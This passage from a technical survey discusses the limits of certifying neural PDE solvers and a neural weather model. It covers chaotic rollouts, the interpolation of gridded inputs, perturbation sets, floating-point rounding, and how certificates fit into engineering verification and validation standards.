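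PINN certificates face a similar problem. The Burgers certificate from Eiras and colleagues took 3.2 days and ended with about six million pieces, as many as in a 2,450 by 2,450 grid. The same resolution in time and three space dimensions would need $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ pieces, which would take about 40,000 years at the same speed. Greedy splitting puts most of the pieces where the bound is loose, so the real number could be much lower. Eiras and colleagues considered PINNs for the Navier–Stokes equations but couldn't test them because the developers had released neither the networks nor the training code.

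### Long simulations and chaos

Many neural operators predict a short stretch of time and then take their own output as the next input. Hsiang and colleagues tested such a *rollout* on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos that also describes unstable flame fronts:

$$u_t + u\,u_x + u_{xx} + \nu u_{xxxx} = 0, \qquad \nu = 0.01.$$

The network has one Fourier layer with 64 channels and advances the solution by 0.1 time units per call. It was run for 25 steps from a smooth starting state, and the residual was certified at each step.

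The certified residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 between steps 9 and 11. At every step, the gap between the certified upper and lower limits was less than 4% for the largest residual and less than 15% for the $L^2$ norm. The jump therefore comes from the network's prediction and not from a loose bound.

The prediction developed sharp features at that point, and the fourth derivative magnifies them. A ripple of height 1 that repeats every 0.1 units along $x$ adds about $0.01 \times (2\pi/0.1)^4 \approx 156{,}000$ to the residual. A plot of the predicted values might look only moderately wrong, since their size need not change much, but the certificate reveals the failure without a reference solution.

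The certificate is much less informative about the accuracy of the first eight steps. Hsiang and colleagues derive a stability bound in which an error can grow exponentially at a rate of $1/(4\nu) = 25$ per time unit, or faster where the predicted solution slopes downwards. Over those eight steps, the bound multiplies any initial error by at least $e^{25 \times 0.8} = e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

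Two nearly flat starting states that differ by a small multiple of $\cos(7x)$ actually separate almost as fast as the bound's rate of 25 allows. When the solution is close to zero, the nonlinear term is negligible and a small wave $\cos(kx)$ grows at the rate $k^2 - \nu k^4$, which is $49 - 24.01 = 24.99$ for $k = 7$. The growth stops when the difference becomes about as large as the solutions themselves, but the bound keeps rising.

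Exponential error growth limits how far ahead any certificate can reach. At a rate of 25, an initial error of 0.000001 grows to 0.1 in 0.46 time units, even if the network makes no further mistakes. Making the initial error ten times smaller adds only 0.09 time units, less than one step. A better proof could use the actual growth rate along the predicted solution, which may be lower, but in a chaotic system small errors still grow exponentially on average.

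Hsiang and colleagues didn't certify the rollout against changes in its starting state either. Running a one-layer network 25 times in a row amounts to running one with 25 Fourier layers, so depth is again the obstacle.

### The weather model

The weather model takes 73 atmospheric variables at points on a global grid spaced 0.25 degrees apart, about 28 km from north to south, and predicts their values six hours later. Hsiang and colleagues certified one property of one forecast, the highest temperature two metres above the ground at 5 p.m. on 15 July 2023 in a rectangle of latitude and longitude that includes California and Nevada.

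The model's grid has about 1,700 points in this rectangle. The sampled maximum of 47.194 °C is the highest prediction at those points, while the certified maximum of 47.240 °C also covers the positions between them. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one graphics processor.

The certified interval is 0.0396 °C wide, so its lower end is about 47.200 °C, slightly above the highest grid value. The hottest point may lie between grid points. The two calculations also differ slightly because the certificate uses exact integrals and a smoothed version of the input.

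The forecast could still be wrong by several degrees, because the certificate only bounds what the model predicts from one fixed input. Measuring the forecast's accuracy requires comparing it with thermometer readings. A residual certificate isn't available as a substitute, because the model was trained on past weather data and has no single known equation to satisfy.

### Inputs between measurement points

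A function-space verifier needs an input defined at every point, but weather data come on a grid. Hsiang and colleagues filled the gaps by writing each variable as a sum of smooth waves on the sphere. They point out that the certificate applies to this chosen function and not to the unknown values between the data points.

The sum may not match the data even at the grid points, because it has only 57,600 adjustable coefficients per variable to fit the grid's 1,038,240 values. The data also come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather with its own errors, rather than from direct measurements.

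A more cautious certificate would cover every function consistent with the data, but this set can be large. Suppose two weather stations 28 km apart both report 30 °C, and the temperature can change by at most 0.5 °C per kilometre. Halfway between them, it could be anywhere from 23 to 37 °C. Covering this range requires a perturbation certificate, which the eight-layer model doesn't have.

### Disturbances outside the perturbation set

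The certificates for neural operators in the previous sections allow the input to change by up to 0.001 at each position. This limit was chosen for the experiments rather than taken from measured sensor error. A badly calibrated instrument might shift every reading by 0.01, and a broken sensor might report zero. Both changes fall outside the allowed range, so the certificates do not bound the network's output in these cases.

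Enlarging the set to cover every imaginable fault loosens the bound and may add inputs that never occur. Describing the faults directly is often better. If the only uncertainty is a common shift $c$ between −0.01 and 0.01, the load is $a_0(x) + c$, which has one unknown number. The verifier can split the range of $c$ into a hundred pieces and bound each one, which is infeasible when every position varies separately. The user then needs evidence from calibration records or fault reports that the list of faults is complete.

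### Rounding

Hsiang and colleagues' integration rules assume exact arithmetic, and so do most verifiers. Rounding in either the verifier's calculation or the network the user runs can invalidate a certificate.

A tight certificate leaves little room for rounding. The standard 16-bit number format can represent temperatures around 320 kelvin only in steps of 0.25 kelvin. Suppose the weather model's exact forecast is 47.23 °C, or 320.38 kelvin. A program that stores it in this format rounds it to 320.5 kelvin, or 47.35 °C, which is above the certified maximum of 47.240 °C. With 32-bit numbers, the steps are 0.00003 kelvin, so storing the result is harmless.

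Rounding inside the network is harder to bound because it adds a small error at every layer. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding a number close to 1 changes it by up to 0.00000006. IBP's bound on this error would grow to about 14 after seven random rotations of a vector of 384 numbers. The true error would be tiny because rotations don't lengthen vectors, but proving this requires a method that tracks how errors cancel.

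Floating-point rounding error can invalidate image classifiers' robustness certificates in practice. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes efficient ways to find inputs that exposed two verifiers as unsound. A classifier is especially vulnerable because a tiny change near a decision boundary can flip its answer. A PDE solver's output varies continuously, so a user can add an allowance for rounding to the certified bound, provided that someone has proved how large the allowance must be.

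When the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* appeared in 2022, only a few verification papers had accounted for floating-point arithmetic. Krukowski and colleagues run their method in a library that always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. They believe their approach is the first to handle rounding, but the survey had already cited three papers that did. Rounding outwards accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's calculation. It also covers those in the deployed network if that network performs the same operations in the same order and with the same precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* stresses that a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

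For neural operators, the Arb library accounts for the verifier's own rounding error. On a two-layer, one-dimensional network, the computation took 54 seconds and returned an interval about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ wide. Hsiang and colleagues leave scaling it to full-size certificates for future work.

### Does the equation describe the real system?

A certified solution error is the distance from the exact solution of the stated equation. Suppose an engineer assumes that the string's tension is 1 when it is really 0.95. Under a uniform load of 1, the equation predicts a sag of 0.125 at the middle, but the real string sags by about 0.1316. A network with a certified error of zero would still underestimate the sag by about 0.0066.

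Engineers use the word *verification* for checking that a program solves its equations correctly and *validation* for checking the equations against experiments. Existing standards require both. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, also requires teams to assess the origin of the input data and the sensitivity of the results, among other things. These requirements apply to simulations in general, and a certificate could serve as evidence that a neural solver meets some of them.

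US nuclear regulations let an analyst assess a reactor's emergency cooling with a realistic simulation if the uncertainty analysis shows a high probability that the temperature and other safety limits hold. The Wilks test described earlier can meet this kind of statistical requirement, so the analyst doesn't have to bound the worst case.

A certificate fits more directly into V&V 20, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for fluid-flow and heat-transfer simulations. Under this standard, engineers compare the gap between simulation and experiment with the combined uncertainty from numerical error, inputs and measurements. They usually estimate the numerical error by refining the grid, and a certified bound could replace that estimate.

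For the string, suppose a network predicts a sag of 0.125 with a certified error of at most 0.001, and an experiment gives 0.132 with a measurement error of at most 0.002. The two errors together can explain a gap of at most 0.003, but the actual gap is 0.007. The engineer might have blamed the network without the certificate, but can now conclude that the equation, the load or the assumed tension must be wrong.
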